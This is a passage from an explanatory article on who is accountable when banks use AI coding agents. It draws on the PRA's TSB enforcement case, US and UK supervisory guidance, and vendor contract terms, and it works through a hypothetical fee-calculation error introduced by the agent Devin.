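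Abarca assured the board in writing that it could rely on the letter, which wasn't in the board's papers. The PRA found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to check it. He also hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller releases had gone badly.

According to the PRA, TSB itself paid £32.7 million to customers who had suffered, and the PRA and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined the bank £48.65 million. These two sums together are almost 1,000 times the executive's fine.

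An executive at a bank that uses agents can't rely on a supplier's word without examining it. Cognition's advertising and Devin's benchmark scores are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a bank's 30-year-old lending program. An executive who told the board that Devin was safe for that program would need evidence from the bank's own tests. If an outside IT company uses the agent, the executive should also ask how that company checks its work, because TSB's trouble came partly from suppliers it had not hired directly.

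The PRA's rule requires an executive to take reasonable steps, which may not prevent an outage, so the case doesn't make a chief information officer liable for every fault an agent introduces. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a comment by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. It leaves open whether the PRA might hold a senior manager liable for failings by the people below them. An agent supervised by an engineer three levels down would be even further removed from the senior manager. TSB had outsourced the design and operation of a whole platform, so the notice doesn't settle whether buying a coding agent counts as outsourcing under the same rules.

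### What supervisors say about agents

In Britain, a senior manager's role determines what they are accountable for. The PRA says banks must assign certain responsibilities, including compliance with its outsourcing rules, to named senior managers. These duties presumably cover a technology failure whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The details may have changed since Abarca's fine, because the regulators were reviewing the regime in 2023. More recently, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

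American supervisors have written about agents specifically but have so far imposed no new duties. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sends the same text to the banks it supervises.

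The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so if an agent writes an ordinary fee calculator, both the agent and the calculator probably fall outside it. A credit-scoring model would presumably still be covered if an agent wrote its code, because the definition depends on what the program calculates. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance.

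The exclusion does not give banks permission to use agents without controls. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework. That is plausible, because the OCC announced at the same time that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

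The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. Under it, OCC examiners can consider who monitors an AI system and who is accountable for its use, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The person accountable for the system's use doesn't have to own each change it makes. A bank could make its head of engineering tools accountable for the bank's use of Devin, and Ana accountable for the upgrade she asked Devin to make. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

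It is less clear how an examiner would classify a coding agent. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers fully human-controlled tools with no access to sensitive data, and the highest covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or finances. In one OCC example, a simple agent that can start transactions is riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

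It would be safer to classify a coding agent by what its code will do. An agent that can't merge or release resembles the drafting model, but its draft may end up deciding what a million customers pay. The same agent could go in a low tier when it edits help pages and a high tier when it works on payments.

American supervisors are also questioning banks directly. In October, Reuters' sources said the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wanted to know how banks limit agents, approve and track their actions, and shut them down. The agencies declined to comment. Separately, the FDIC has asked for advice on how its technology examinations can distinguish badly managed adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. This gives banks that try out agents in a test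 environment some reason to hope for a sympathetic examiner.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines on separation of duties affect who may approve an agent's change, but they don't determine which executive is accountable if the change fails.

### What a bank can recover from the vendor

How much a bank can recover from the vendor after repaying its customers depends on their contract. Large banks generally negotiate their own contracts and keep them private. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $3 million a year for an agent and loses $10 million because of a fault would bear at least $7 million of the loss.

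Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to seek contract terms that cover liability for errors or unauthorised actions that harm customers, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. A bank needs the word "errors" in that clause because an agent that miscalculates a fee while doing its assigned task has done nothing unauthorised. The firm also recommends audit rights, cooperation with investigations, and notice of incidents and major changes. Notice of changes would help the bank record which version of an agent wrote which code. Older contracts may not require this notice, since vendors can add agents or switch models under agreements that predate those changes.

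Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) stresses that its suggestions on contracts are the law firm's views and not OCC requirements, so banks are free to accept weaker terms.

Even with a generous clause, the bank would have to show that the agent caused the loss. The vendor could reply that the bank wrote the request, chose the tests and approved the result. It could also point to its published advice. Cognition recommends protecting the main branch, so a bank that hadn't done so would have a weak complaint if Devin merged a bad change.

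A bank may have a stronger claim for its losses if an outside IT company used the agent. The IT company's contract to supply finished software is more likely to promise that the software will work as specified than Cognition's contract to supply a tool for making it. The bank would claim against the IT company, which could then try to recover the money from Cognition.

### A faulty fee calculation

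A hypothetical American bank charges $12 a month for an account and waives the fee if the average balance is at least $1,500. Ana asks the coding agent Devin to translate the old fee program into a newer language. The old program averages the balance over every day of the month. The new one averages the entries in a database that records a balance only when it changes.

Suppose a customer has $2,000 for the first 25 days of a 30-day month and $500 for the last five. The true average is $1,750, so the customer owes nothing. The database has only two entries, $2,000 and $500, so the new program averages those to get $1,250 and charges the fee. Another customer has $500 for 25 days and then $4,000 for five. That customer's true average is $1,083, but the program calculates $2,250 and waives a fee it should have charged.

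The made-up customers in the tests all have a new balance every day, so both programs give the same results. Tom has already reviewed 30 pull requests when he opens this one at six in the evening. He sees a tidy description and passing tests and approves it in four minutes. Ana merges it, and the pipeline releases it overnight. Because some customers pay too much and others too little, the bank's total fee income hardly changes, and nobody notices for three months. By then the program has charged 30,000 customers a month the wrong amount, and the errors total $1.08 million.

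Inside the bank, Ana should explain the change, because she asked for it and merged it. If Devin made the commit under its own name, a rule that holds developers accountable only for code they commit might not cover her, so the bank needs to name the requester as the owner. Tom should explain his approval. But his manager should explain why he had 31 reviews in a day, and whoever maintains the fee rules should explain why no test included an account with few payments. Disciplining Tom alone would not reduce the review load or add the missing test.

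The bank answers to the OCC. An examiner could ask which executive is accountable for the bank's use of Devin, and whether Tom had a practical chance of catching the error. In Britain, the senior manager responsible for technology might have to show what steps they had taken. If that manager had seen reports of overloaded reviewers and had begun to limit how many changes agents could submit, one faulty program probably wouldn't justify a fine. A manager who had told the board that review was working, without having looked at any figures, would be closer to Abarca's position.

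A bank owes customers the money they lose to faulty code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Under the OCC's framework, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The framework suggests that after an AI system makes an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify the repayments.

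Here the bank can run the old program on the three months of balances to find the wrong charges, including those on accounts that have since closed. Refunding $12 each time won't always be enough, because the fee may have overdrawn an account and caused a rent payment to fail. If the bank has Devin write the refund program, an engineer should test it on accounts with few payments, since Devin could misread the database the same way again. The bank could also try to collect from the customers it undercharged, if their contracts allow it, but it would probably be wiser not to.

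The bank will probably recover little from Cognition. Even if its contract covers up to $500,000 for errors that harm customers, that is less than half of the refunds alone, and the bank would still have to prove its claim. The session record would be important evidence. If Ana had told Devin to average the balance over every calendar day, the bank could show that the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. If she had written only "translate the fee program", Cognition could argue that nobody had told Devin how the new database stored balances.
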